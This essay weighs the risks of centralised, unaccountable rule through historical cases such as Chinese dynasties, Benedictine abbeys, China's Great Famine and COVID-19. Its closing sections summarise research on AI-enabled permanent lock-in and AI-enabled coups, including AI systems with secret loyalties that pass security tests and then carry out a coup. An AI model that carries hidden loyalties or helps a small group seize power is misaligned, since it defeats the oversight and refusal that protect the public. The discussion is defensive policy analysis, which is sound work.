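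An army sized to prevent a revolution may leave a large area undefended. Rival European states spent more on their armies than was economically efficient, which gave them extra protection against invaders. Ko and colleagues argue that China was therefore more vulnerable to occasional disasters. During the Mongol invasions of the thirteenth century, China's population fell by roughly 30 million, or about a third. It may have dropped by another quarter when the Mongols' Yuan dynasty collapsed in the fourteenth century. Before 1750, China had five wars that killed more than five million people each, and Europe had two.

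These figures are rough. Official records show China's population falling from over 50 million to 7 million after the Han dynasty collapsed, but a modern estimate puts the later figure at 23 million, because a failing state also stops counting people properly. Fragmentation did not protect Europe from the Black Death, which crossed its borders easily in the fourteenth century and caused the only great continent-wide drop in population after the fall of Rome.

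A harder problem is that China was both more centralised than Europe and closer to the steppe. Its larger losses may have come from more dangerous enemies as much as from having a single government, and a comparison of only two regions cannot reliably separate these causes. Some evidence does favour the economists' explanation, which is centralisation. The two populations fluctuated by similar amounts before AD 400, when empires ruled both regions, and between 400 and 600, when both were fragmented. The fluctuations differed only after China reunited and Europe did not. However, population estimates for those centuries are especially poor.

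For the same reason, a simple comparison of how long centralised and dispersed states last would be misleading. If severe threats drive people to unite, centralised states will tend to have more dangerous enemies and may therefore fall sooner. Alternatively, small states on a dangerous frontier may disappear so quickly that only empires leave much of a record, which would make centralisation look better than it is.

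The number of European states kept rising after 1100, when outside threats had eased, and China's periods of disunity became much shorter after 1300. Ko, Koyama and Sng accept other explanations for these changes, including Europe's independent cities and powerful Church, and the examinations Chinese emperors used to weaken the old aristocracy.

Whether Chinese centralisation lasted depends on whether one counts dynasties or the empire. According to Chi Xu, another of Scheffer's co-authors, dynasties lasted at most around 300 years. The empire survived until 1912 because people kept rebuilding it. Its survival did not protect the people who lived through a change of dynasty, just as the survival of Holling's fir forest did not protect individual trees from budworm outbreaks.

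The model's case for fragmentation also depends on how quickly power fades with distance. The eleventh-century Chinese scholar Shen Kuo calculated that a soldier needed one porter to carry supplies on an 18-day march and three on a 31-day march. Aircraft and satellites have removed much of that limit. A modern central authority could cover several frontiers far better than a Roman emperor, although it might still misunderstand what was happening on them.

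### Benedictine abbeys

Few states have lasted as long as some monasteries. *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008) covers every Benedictine abbey that ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. The 133 abbeys had lasted 604 years on average by 2008. The average falls to 463 years if one excludes the years before AD 1000 and any temporary closures, and counts an abbey that closed completely and later reopened as two foundations. That gives 150 foundations, which ended as follows.

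| What happened | Share of foundations | Average lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Outside forces closed the abbey | 53% | 568 years |
| Mismanagement, such as insolvency or loss of discipline | 13% | 387 years |
| Failure of control, including hostile takeover | 7% | 313 years |
| Change into a collegiate church, where members could own property | 6% | 325 years |
| Voluntary closure | 4% | 540 years |
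| Still open | 17% | not given |

The three kinds of internal failure closed 26% of the foundations. Rost and colleagues call these "agency problems", which arise when the people in charge of an organisation serve themselves instead of its purpose. Some abbots lived in luxury, for example. But the most recent closure of this kind was in 1862, and Rost and colleagues think the abbeys' system of government prevented more.

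An abbot has a great deal of authority. He is responsible for the abbey's spiritual life and finances, delegates the work, and chooses his own deputy, though the monks judge whether the deputy is suitable. The monks also elect the abbot, traditionally for life but recently for twelve years in some abbeys. They vote on new members and major business decisions. A smaller council of elected monks and abbey officials advises the abbot but can overrule him only in rare cases.

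Elections do not help if the abbot and the monks enrich themselves together, so abbeys also have outside checks. Each abbey belongs to a congregation, a regional association of independent abbeys. Every four or five years the congregation sends delegates to inspect the abbey, a procedure called visitation. They examine the accounts, interview the monks, and look for lapses in discipline and abuses of authority. The congregation also supervises the election of abbots and settles disputes that the monks cannot resolve themselves.

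In Bovens's terms, an abbot answers to two forums, one inside the abbey and one made up of outside visitors. The visitors come from other monasteries, so they know what a well-run abbey looks like, but they do not depend on the abbot for their positions. This arrangement combines strong leadership with accountability and has existed in some form for centuries.

It is less clear that accountability made the abbeys last. Rost and her co-authors had no comparison group of similar abbeys without elections or visitors. The abbeys also had land, a shared faith and a written rule from the sixth century, and candidates spent more than four years on probation before becoming full members. Any of these might explain their long lives. Congregations and visitation became more elaborate over time, so an abbey that failed in 1100 may not have had the outside checks that exist now.

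The 26% figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because an abbey that a government closed in 1803 could not go bankrupt in 1850. If outside forces had spared the 53%, some of those abbeys would surely have failed later through mismanagement. The paper also acknowledges that monks' wealth and bad reputations may have encouraged the closures it attributes to outsiders.

Good management gave abbeys little protection against a hostile state. During the sixteenth-century Reformation and the secularisation of the early nineteenth century, rulers closed well-run abbeys along with badly run ones. Each abbey managed itself and its finances independently, but they all depended on the tolerance of a few governments, so one hostile government could close many of them at once.

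There are other reasons for caution. Monks commit themselves for life, and the authors warn that cohesive communities that are hard to leave can develop groupthink or submit to a dictatorial leader. An abbey is also a small community of volunteers who agree about its purpose, whereas a world authority would govern people who had not volunteered and would have no neighbouring authority to send visitors.

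### Survivorship bias

Looking only at the institutions that have lasted longest leads to survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from survivors without considering the cases that failed. The abbey study partly avoids this error by including abbeys that closed. If it had covered only the 17% of foundations that remain open, any practice those abbeys shared would have looked like a reason for their survival, even if most of the abbeys that closed had the same practice.

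The bias is especially relevant to centralised rule because a single ruler makes very good and very bad outcomes more likely, as Sah argued. Suppose 100 states each have one ruler. Ten have unusually good institutions and a 0.1% chance of ending each year, while the other 90 have a 2% chance. Another 100 states share power, and each has a 0.5% chance. After a thousand years, about four of the one-ruler states remain, and probably one or none of the power-sharing states. A historian who examined only the survivors would conclude that rule by one person makes states last. Yet half of the one-ruler states end within about 40 years, while it takes about 138 years for half of the power-sharing states to end.

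Survivorship bias may also affect the finding that states become more likely to end as they age. A kingdom that lasted five years was less likely to leave inscriptions, coins or an entry in an encyclopedia. Suppose the true hazard rate is a constant 1% a year, so that about 40% of states end in their first fifty years, but historians know of only half of those. In the surviving record, about 25% of states would appear to end in the first fifty years and 40% of the remainder in the next fifty, so the risk would seem to rise with age. This bias could well make very young states look safer than they were. It is a weaker explanation for a rise that continued for two centuries, since historians are unlikely to have missed many states that lasted 150 years.

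### Who suffers when a state falls?

Even perfect data on the lifespans of states would not show how their people fared. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp argues that collapse was often less of a disaster for ordinary people than for their rulers. He calls societies that a few people dominate "Goliaths" and expects them to grow fragile as inequality and competition between elites increase. The Irish Times (2025) reports that he draws on 324 case studies and rejects Hobbes's view that life without strong rulers must be nasty, brutish and short.

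A review in The Tyee (2025) summarises Kemp's best-known example, which is that people ate better and grew taller after the Western Roman Empire fell. Some collapses were violent, but others were almost tranquil, and many people may have noticed little except that tax collection stopped. Kemp has also cited a calculation that wealth inequality in the late western empire was about three-quarters of the theoretical maximum. If a state takes nearly everything its subjects produce beyond what they need to live, they may lose little when it collapses.

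Taller skeletons after a collapse are evidence about nutrition, but only among the survivors and their descendants. If war or disease kills a large part of the population, the survivors have more land each and their children may grow taller. Average height can therefore rise even though the collapse was terrible for those who died in it. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins, in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), gave a much darker account of the same period, in which good pottery and tiled roofs disappeared from ordinary homes. Both accounts may be partly right, since people can eat more meat while their housing gets worse.

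Kemp's argument is a useful correction to histories that rely on what emperors and nobles wrote about their own downfall, but he is also short of evidence. According to Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026), he is aware that 99.99% of the people who lived in these millennia are missing from the historical record. Otchere (2026), in a review of the book, calls Kemp's views on the origin and nature of the state debatable and complains that he offers no way forward. Smaje (2026), in *Remember David*, is more sympathetic and thinks Kemp's framework is clear without oversimplifying the history, though he too spends most of his review on disagreements.

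China's population losses show that collapse can cause great harm. Where an empire ended in invasion or civil war, millions of farmers died, many from hunger and disease rather than in battle. A quiet end was more likely where people could feed themselves and no army was coming to replace the one that had left. Most people today live in cities and depend on distant farms, power stations and ports, so they would probably fare worse than a Roman peasant if the organisations that run them stopped working.

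North Korea's regime survived a famine that killed many of its people, but a people can also outlive its state. Poland's neighbours divided the last of its territory in 1795, and it did not regain independence until 1918. The Polish population grew during that time, though Poland would count as a failure in a table of how long states last.

Human extinction does not appear in the historical record. People survived the fall of every past state, and if a disaster had killed everyone, nobody would have been left to record it. We therefore cannot use the hazard rates of past states to work out how likely extinction is, or whether a central authority would make it less likely.

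## What goes wrong when rulers cannot be held to account?

A ruler who answers to nobody may deal badly with a danger because his subordinates hide bad news from him, or because he knows about the danger but gains little by protecting the public. He may also be the wrong person for the job, and nobody can replace him.

### Bad news that never arrives

In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled in Bucharest. He had spoken to tens of thousands of cheering people in the same square in 1968. This time the crowd jeered, and film of the speech shows his shock. He and his wife were executed four days later.

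*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes Ceauşescu as a victim of a problem that the economist Ronald Wintrobe identified. The more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to say anything he might dislike, so he knows less about what they think and has more reason to fear them. Wintrobe (2001) starts his analysis from this insecurity and concludes that repression alone is not enough to keep a dictator in power.

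The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a preference one does not privately hold. It hides people's discontent from each other as well as from the ruler. Suppose one person in a group of ten will protest whatever happens, a second will join if one other person is protesting, a third if two are, and so on. All ten end up protesting. If the second person instead waits for two others, the first protests alone. The two groups look the same the day before, so a revolution can surprise even the people who take part in it.

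Gehlbach and his co-authors put Wintrobe's idea into a model. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a ruler is popular, and that crowds always cheer a popular ruler. If they cheer an unpopular ruler only 10% of the time, cheering raises the chance that he is popular to 87%. If people are so frightened that they cheer an unpopular ruler 90% of the time, the chance rises only to 43%. The ruler can then call out the security forces, perhaps unnecessarily, or hold them back and risk losing power.

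However, Gehlbach and colleagues find that repression does not always make a ruler less secure. A very repressive ruler already pays for large forces, so he can call them out every time. A moderately repressive one is more likely to repeat Ceauşescu's mistake of gambling that the cheers are genuine. This is bad for the public, because a ruler can survive without ever finding out what people think. Problems that his police can't do much about, such as a failed harvest, may also go unreported.

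Rulers often make the problem worse through the people they appoint. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) observes that dictators almost always end up short of information and surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates. A competent subordinate is more useful but also more dangerous to the ruler. The paper cites a count by the political scientist Milan Svolik that coups removed 205 of the 303 authoritarian rulers who fell between 1945 and 2002. Elected leaders have flatterers too, but they also have opponents and journalists who benefit from publishing bad news.

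### What the threat of removal does

A well-informed ruler still needs a reason to act. Robert Barro (1973) and John Ferejohn (1986) developed the basic models of how elections provide one. In Ferejohn's version, the steps are roughly these:

1. Voters cannot see how hard an office-holder works, only how well things turn out.
2. They set a standard and re-elect anyone who meets it.
3. The office-holder compares what he could gain now by neglecting or robbing them with what he would gain by staying in office.
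4. He meets the standard if staying is worth more.

Suppose a ruler can take up to 100 for himself each term. If nobody can remove him, he takes all of it. Now suppose voters can remove him, he values each term's income at 80% of the previous one's, and he gets nothing after he leaves. If voters re-elect him as long as he takes no more than 20, he can expect 20 + 16 + 12.8 and so on, which adds up to 100. That is as much as he would get by taking everything at once and losing office, so voters must let him take at least 20 each term. If they catch only half of all thefts, they must allow 33. If they catch every theft but also remove half of the rulers who behaved well, they must allow 60, because a ruler then gains less from behaving well.

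In Ferejohn's model, the threat of removal is enough to restrain a ruler, even if every possible replacement is just as selfish. But the threat fails in a ruler's last permitted term. Ferejohn also showed that a ruler can play voters off against each other if each votes only on their own benefits.

### How many supporters does a ruler need?

Dictators also depend on supporters, though usually on far fewer than democratic leaders do. Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), starts from the size of two groups. The selectorate is everyone who could support a ruler, such as all adult citizens in a democracy or the senior officers in a military junta. The winning coalition is the supporters the ruler needs to stay in power.

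Suppose a government has $100 million, which it can spend on flood defences worth $50 to each citizen or on gifts to its essential supporters. A ruler who needs 1,000 supporters can give each $100,000, which they will prefer to the defences. If he needs ten million, each would get only $10, so he does better to build the defences. Supporters will also stay loyal for less money when the selectorate, the pool of people from which a ruler can draw supporters, is much larger than the coalition he needs, because a new ruler could easily replace them.

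Quiroz Flores and Smith (2012), in *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters*, studied how earthquakes, floods and similar events affect leaders' hold on power. Where leaders needed a large coalition to stay in power, a disaster by itself had little effect on protests or on their time in office, but a high death toll led to more protests and earlier removal. Where leaders needed only a small coalition, disasters made them less secure, perhaps because homeless people in camps can organise more easily, but the number of deaths made little difference.

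A ruler who depends on a small coalition has less political reason to enforce building codes, and Quiroz Flores and Smith think this explains why many more people die in disasters under such rulers. Censorship may be part of the explanation, since people are unlikely to protest about a death toll they haven't heard.

*The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Kahn, 2005) compared 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Rich countries had as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths. *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (Tol, 2021), a later review of the research, also found that democracy and good government reduce vulnerability. These comparisons are evidence against the idea that rulers protect people better when they don't have to worry about votes. They do not prove that elections save lives, because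 democracies differ from other countries in many ways and a newly elected government inherits its predecessor's buildings.

### Who gets power, and who keeps it?

Removal also lets people correct a bad choice of ruler. Suppose half of all possible rulers are bad. If nobody can remove them, the chance of having a bad one is still 50% in the fifth term. If people keep good rulers and replace each bad one with a random newcomer at the end of the term, the chance falls to 3% by the fifth term. If they recognise a bad ruler only half the time, it falls to 16%. The last two figures assume that bad rulers let elections go ahead.

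The candidates may not be a random sample either. When Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang paid students in Bangalore based on their self-reported dice rolls, those who seemed to cheat were more likely to want government jobs. In a similar experiment in Denmark, where corruption is rare, the more honest students preferred public service. This suggests that jobs with opportunities for abuse attract people who would abuse them, although students who want government jobs are very different from dictators.

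The evidence on how dictators reach office is better. Egorov and Sonin report that most new authoritarian leaders take power by overthrowing the previous one. This selects for people who are good at organising a coup and willing to risk one, traits that have little to do with the ability to prevent a pandemic. Even if secure power made rulers behave better, as some people argue, they would still have to gain office first, so how they are selected would still matter.

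### China's Great Famine

Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in rural China from 1959 to 1961, more than in any other famine in history. Yet the countryside as a whole had enough food, according to *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015). After the government took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had about 2,300 calories of food per person per day. The paper estimates that about 800 would have been enough to prevent mass deaths, and about 1,900 enough to support heavy labour and keep children healthy.

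Some places must therefore have had far less than others. Meng and her colleagues found that, across 19 provinces, death rates during the famine were higher where people grew more grain per head, which was not true in other years. Because officials had exaggerated the harvests, the researchers estimated output from weather, land and population. Using the number of people of each age in the 1990 census, they also found more missing children in fertile counties.

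Their explanation is that the government took a larger share of grain from productive regions and fixed the amounts in advance, using harvests from two or more years earlier. They illustrate this with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food. In a normal year, region A grows 250 tons and region B grows 170. The government takes 106 tons from A and 29 from B and sends them to the city. In a bad year, both harvests fall by a fifth, to 200 and 136 tons, but the government still takes the same amounts, which leaves A with 94 tons and B with 107. People starve in the more fertile region, although the country has 336 tons and needs only 300.

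If this is right, deaths should rise with the gap between the harvest the government expected and the actual harvest. Meng and colleagues found this pattern in the years 1954 to 1964 and calculated that inflexible collection explains 32 to 43% of the famine deaths.

We can't treat this figure as the share of deaths due to unaccountable rule. China was poor, decades of war had ruined its roads and railways, and checking a harvest could take over a year. An elected government would have struggled with the same problems. The Chinese government also abolished private trade in grain, so nobody could buy food where it was plentiful and sell it where people were starving.

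But politics made the information much worse. A purge in 1957 removed many of the officials who could have estimated the harvest. About seven men made nearly all the decisions on grain, and Mao Zedong cut their meetings from twice a week to six a year. Local leaders under-reported harvests to keep grain, or over-reported them to win promotion. Meng and her co-authors suggest that fixed amounts had an advantage here, because people have less reason to lie in local reports if the government ignores them. However, a government that ignores local reports also misses the accurate ones.

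The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of the danger of famine at a party meeting in Lushan in July 1959. Mao denounced him, and Peng lost his post. The government collected that year's grain around November, about four months after Peng's warning, so it had enough time to decide to take less. Death rates were highest the following spring. The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, and it ended the famine in 1961 by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside.

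Throughout the famine, provincial officials were accountable to their superiors but not to the peasants. James Kung and Shuo Chen attribute about 16% of the deaths to political radicalism among officials, whose careers depended on pleasing the centre. After the famine, the government blamed the weather and corrupt officials and let peasants punish local leaders, but Mao remained party chairman until he died in 1976.

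### Sen's claim and its exceptions

The economist Amartya Sen argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine. As Quiroz Flores and Smith report, he thought elections, free reporting and open criticism would give any government good reasons to prevent one. India is his main example. Around three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule. Independent India stayed poor and had severe droughts, but no famine on anything like that scale.

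Critics have proposed several exceptions to Sen's claim, including Bihar in India in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Far fewer people died in these cases than in Bengal or China, and people dispute whether they were famines. Sudan is a harder case because it had an elected government in 1988, when a famine killed a very large number of people in the south. The government was fighting a civil war there and did not need southern votes, so selectorate theory would predict the neglect. Replying that Sudan was not a functioning democracy makes Sen's claim easier to defend but less informative.

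Jean Drèze and Sen also pointed out a serious limit of Indian democracy. China's ordinary death rate had fallen well below India's, and they calculated that this gap meant about as many extra deaths in India every eight years as the famine had caused in China. Malnutrition that affects millions of children over many years usually doesn't make news or bring down governments the way a famine does.

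### Do voters punish preparation?

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) provides the strongest evidence against relying on voters. It compares votes with federal disaster spending in American counties at presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. When relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points in that county, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, won no detectable votes.

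By one estimate, $1 spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. The same researchers roughly calculate that spending an extra $1 per American on preparedness would have produced a net benefit of about $4 billion. Governments probably fund the best projects first, so the real gain might be smaller, but it would have to be very much smaller to justify the existing balance between relief and preparedness.

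Voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, and ignored money for clearing debris. They did not respond more strongly to spending in the last year before an election. These results are more specific than the short-sightedness that the paper's title blames.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, doubt that voters are indifferent to prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% would put prevention before relief and 20% the reverse. This preference persisted after respondents were given arguments for relief, and ballot measures on prevention passed as often as other measures. Favouring prevention in a survey requires no sacrifice, but voters may want it and still not reward it if they never hear that anyone has done it. Gilens and colleagues also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents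 care more about relief.

An unelected ruler can spend on disaster preparation, such as flood walls, even if voters wouldn't notice it. But he can also choose not to, and the research on disaster deaths gives little sign that unelected rulers usually prepare better than elected ones.

### Democracies and autocracies in the pandemic

COVID-19 at first looked like a counterexample. In the early months, countries that were more democratic reported more deaths per person, and China's government reported few deaths for almost three years.

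Official counts of COVID-19 deaths were often wrong. A better measure is excess deaths, the number of deaths above what one would expect in normal times. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, compared with about 5.4 million reported COVID-19 deaths. Ariel Karlinsky and Dmitry Kobak found that excess deaths in Belarus, Nicaragua and Uzbekistan were more than ten times the reported figure. Democracies can undercount too. The WHO's estimate for India was 4.7 million, about ten times the official count, and the Indian government rejected it. Many countries, including many autocracies, publish no usable death records, so nobody can make a full comparison.

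China handled information about Covid-19 badly but controlled its spread well. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new disease. The government then suppressed the virus with strict lockdowns. It ended them abruptly in December 2022, when many of the oldest people had not had a booster vaccine. It reported about 60,000 hospital deaths over the next five weeks, but Hong Xiao and colleagues estimated 1.87 million excess deaths in two months, with a wide margin of error. Even by that estimate, China lost about 1.3 people per thousand, compared with more than three in the United States.

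An unaccountable government can protect its people better than a badly performing democracy. But New Zealand, Taiwan and South Korea, which have elections and a free press, also kept deaths very low in the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic. The type of regime seems to have mattered less than whether the government was competent and whether people cooperated with it.

### Which checks catch which errors?

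Elections protect people best when voters can see the harm and the victims can vote. They do much less for people outside the ruler's coalition, such as the southern Sudanese, and very little against a kind of disaster that has never happened.

If the problem is that bad news doesn't reach the top, a free press may help more. Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess found that Indian state governments responded more to disasters where people had better access to information and where elections were more competitive. All these states held elections, so the right to vote alone cannot explain the difference.

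Voters can reward preparation only if somebody makes it visible to them. In the late 1990s the US government gave 57 communities grants for Project Impact, a disaster preparedness programme that involved local businesses and residents. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats' vote share changed by 1.9 points more in their favour in the counties that received grants than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this result only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. Auditors could also make preparation visible before a disaster by publishing how ready each district is.

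Even a small group of insiders may be enough to stop an erratic ruler. In 1964 senior Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev, partly because they considered some of his decisions reckless. Soviet citizens had no say, and his colleagues were protecting their own positions as well as the country. Because such a group doesn't answer to the public, it can remove a dangerous leader and still ignore a famine.

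Harsher punishment can make some errors harder to catch. An official who expects to lose his job over a bad harvest has a strong reason to claim the harvest was good. To address the same problem, American aviation regulators offer pilots limited protection from penalties if they promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected the reports since 1976.

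## Could centralised control become permanent?

Khrushchev's colleagues could remove him because he could not govern the Soviet Union without them. Other tyrannies have ended when the ruler died and his successors changed course, or when richer and freer countries defeated them or made their officials doubt the system. Some researchers think advanced AI could weaken all these limits, so that a ruler or small group might keep control for as long as they wanted.

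### How tyrannies have ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether past ones were just unlucky. He uses "totalitarian" for regimes that try to remake human nature through an official ideology, a single party, police terror, and control of the media, the army and the economy. The main ones did not last long. Nazi Germany fell after twelve years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died in 1953, and China moved away from Mao's policies soon after his death in 1976.

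Caplan thinks the Nazi, Soviet and Maoist regimes could have lasted much longer. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, and Hitler's generals had favoured a less aggressive foreign policy. Caplan writes that Hitler faced no serious internal opposition. This is an overstatement, since army officers nearly killed Hitler with a bomb in July 1944, though Germany was losing the war by then. Stalin and Mao stayed in power while millions of their subjects starved. Reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good, because the new leaders no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth.

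On this account, succession was the weak point. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers and admitted that Stalin had been a tyrant. The men who replaced him stopped discussion of this, but as they aged it became hard to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years. In 1985 they chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54, and his moderate reforms grew into larger and larger changes.

Caplan thinks the new leaders lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can prevent such comparisons by isolating itself, as Communist Albania did, but then it cannot borrow foreign ideas and falls behind its rivals. It may fall so far behind that they can remove it at little risk to themselves.

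North Korea is an awkward case for Caplan. Power passed from father to son in 1994 and again in 2011, and Kim Jong-un did not liberalise the country, although he reportedly went to school in Switzerland. A hereditary ruler with nuclear weapons and a powerful neighbour's support may escape Caplan's dilemma for a long time. Still, the regime has lasted only 78 years, far short of the thousand that Caplan worries about.

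He says less about the people who carry out a ruler's orders. The Romanian army changed sides the day after Ceauşescu's last speech. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Officials can also resist quietly, by working slowly or passing information to the other side.

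### Caplan's 5%

A totalitarian world government would have no free countries beside it, so its officials would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible, and its economy could stagnate without a rival overtaking it. Caplan thinks stagnation might even help the regime last, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid all change that threatens the regime". A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as stable.

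He estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He also explains how new information would change the estimate.

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall in the next thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents are free to choose | 3% |
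| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter. If a single world state carries a 25% risk and the total risk is 5%, the chance of a single world state can be at most 20%. Yet Caplan writes that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means even 50%, the total should be at least 12.5%. He could reply that a world government might leave many countries formally independent, as the European Union has. The gap between 0.1% and 25% is still more informative than the 5%, because it shows he expects nearly all the danger to come through political unification.

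Caplan's worry is therefore almost the opposite of Bostrom's. He fears that exaggerated alarm about other catastrophes will persuade people to accept a world government, which may then become totalitarian. He concedes that a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were really doomed without decisive action. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present order does. Caplan answered that any world government would begin democratically, but that if it later turned bad, no outside world would remain as a safety valve. He also doubted that the first country to make a breakthrough in AI could keep it to itself long enough to subdue the others.

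Caplan does not expect better surveillance to make regimes last much longer, because the threat comes from secret sceptics inside the party. He is more worried about brain scans that could expose them, genetic selection for obedience, and drugs that would extend a leader's life. Anders Sandberg calculated that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most lose power in other ways first. But the average is a poor guide to rulers such as Stalin and Mao, who stayed in power until they died and had already dealt with nearly every other threat to their rule.

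### How AI could keep a regime's goals fixed

Holden Karnofsky argued that events this century could fix the course of civilisation for billions of years, but later conceded in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that his case for such lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make a much fuller case in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They argue that once AI can do every task as well and as cheaply as a person, somebody could build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They mostly leave aside whether anyone would do it.

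The founders would first have to record their goals in enough detail. A written constitution always leaves gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest storing a whole mind instead, such as a digital copy of a human brain or an AI system that had discussed many difficult cases with the founders. When a new dilemma arose, the institution could start up the stored mind and ask it.

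The record must then survive without errors. Suppose each stored digit has a 1% chance of changing before anyone checks it. If a computer keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the chance of a wrong digit falls to about 0.03%. With nine copies, it is about one in 80 million. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them on different continents and replace any that were destroyed.

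A permanent regime would also need its AI workers to be loyal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI systems reliably share their designers' goals (the alignment problem), but they think the problem would be easier for a regime that already dominated the world. Human-level systems would be enough, and since the regime could ban competing systems, it could use very slow and expensive methods to check its own. If the problem turned out to be unsolvable, they would expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge, which would not restore human freedom either.

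Loyal systems might still change as they learned about the world. To prevent this, the institution could regularly reset them to an earlier state, or have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, describe the situation to each in a different way, and see whether they agreed. If some argument kept changing the copies' values, the institution could stop its systems from encountering it. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy, technology and social change.

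Finally, the regime would have to survive disasters and enemies. By one estimate, the risk of existential catastrophe from natural causes is about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a civilisation has only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. But asteroids and supervolcanoes do most of their damage by blocking sunlight and killing crops, and nuclear-powered AI systems would not need crops.

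To guard against enemies, the regime could assign one loyal AI system to watch each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year, to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain may use. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost several times the world's GDP. The price would have to fall about 600-fold to reach the $140 per person in Bostrom's calculation. Estimates of past falls in computing prices range from 6-fold to 300-fold per decade, so this could take 11 to 36 years if the trend continued. Finnveden and his co-authors think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

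They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid but are less certain about loyalty. Their main doubt about defence is whether a cyberattack could cripple a highly centralised world everywhere at once. Keeping nine copies of a program protects against random damage, but not against a flaw that all nine share. Error correction would also preserve the founders' mistakes, so a regime might stay faithful to its goals and still be wrong about how to survive.

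The case for near-permanent stability depends on a larger political assumption that an institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to create it. Such an institution need not be a tyranny. Its founders could make it able to withstand rebellion but still let people change it by voting, which would lock in the procedure while leaving policies open to change.

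### Soldiers and officials who would not refuse

A small group could get some of the way to dominance by force. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways in which AI systems better than top human experts at tasks such as cyberattacks, strategy and weapons design could help somebody seize a country:

- A head of state or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that one leader.
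- The head of an AI company could build systems with secret loyalties. Military robots might pass every security test and later carry out a coup, for example.
- A few officials or executives could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to gain power until a coup was possible.

AI could make centralised control harder to reverse by reducing a ruler's dependence on other people. Suppose a coup needs a hundred officers, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing or giving the plan away. The chance that all of them go along with it is only about 0.6%. A hundred copies of one AI system are more like a single officer, because if one obeys, the rest probably will too. Davidson and colleagues add that strikes and civil disobedience might have no effect after the coup if AI systems did the work. The new ruler could even replace the supporters who had helped him, including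 the kind of insiders who have removed most dictators in the past.

The same uniformity could protect the public, because if developers successfully trained the model to refuse illegal orders, all hundred copies would refuse. Davidson and colleagues therefore want rules against misuse and audits for secret loyalties, and they want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

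Secret loyalties would be a problem for dictators too. A ruler who cannot inspect an AI system has to trust the people who built it, and they might have made it loyal to themselves. He would also need engineers and workers, who could refuse to cooperate, until AI systems could build and check their own successors and run the power stations and chip factories. An attempt at permanent rule is therefore easiest to stop before AI has replaced these people, although the ruler's opponents may not recognise this opportunity while they have it.

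Seizing a country is also much easier than seizing the world. In a shorter post on AI-enabled coups (2025), Davidson suggests that somebody who wanted to rule the world might do best to take over the United States first, or whichever country led in AI, and then expand. Expanding from one country to the whole world has much less precedent than a coup. Other nuclear powers would have strong reason to resist, and the country would need an AI advantage large enough to overcome their weapons.

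### How likely is it?

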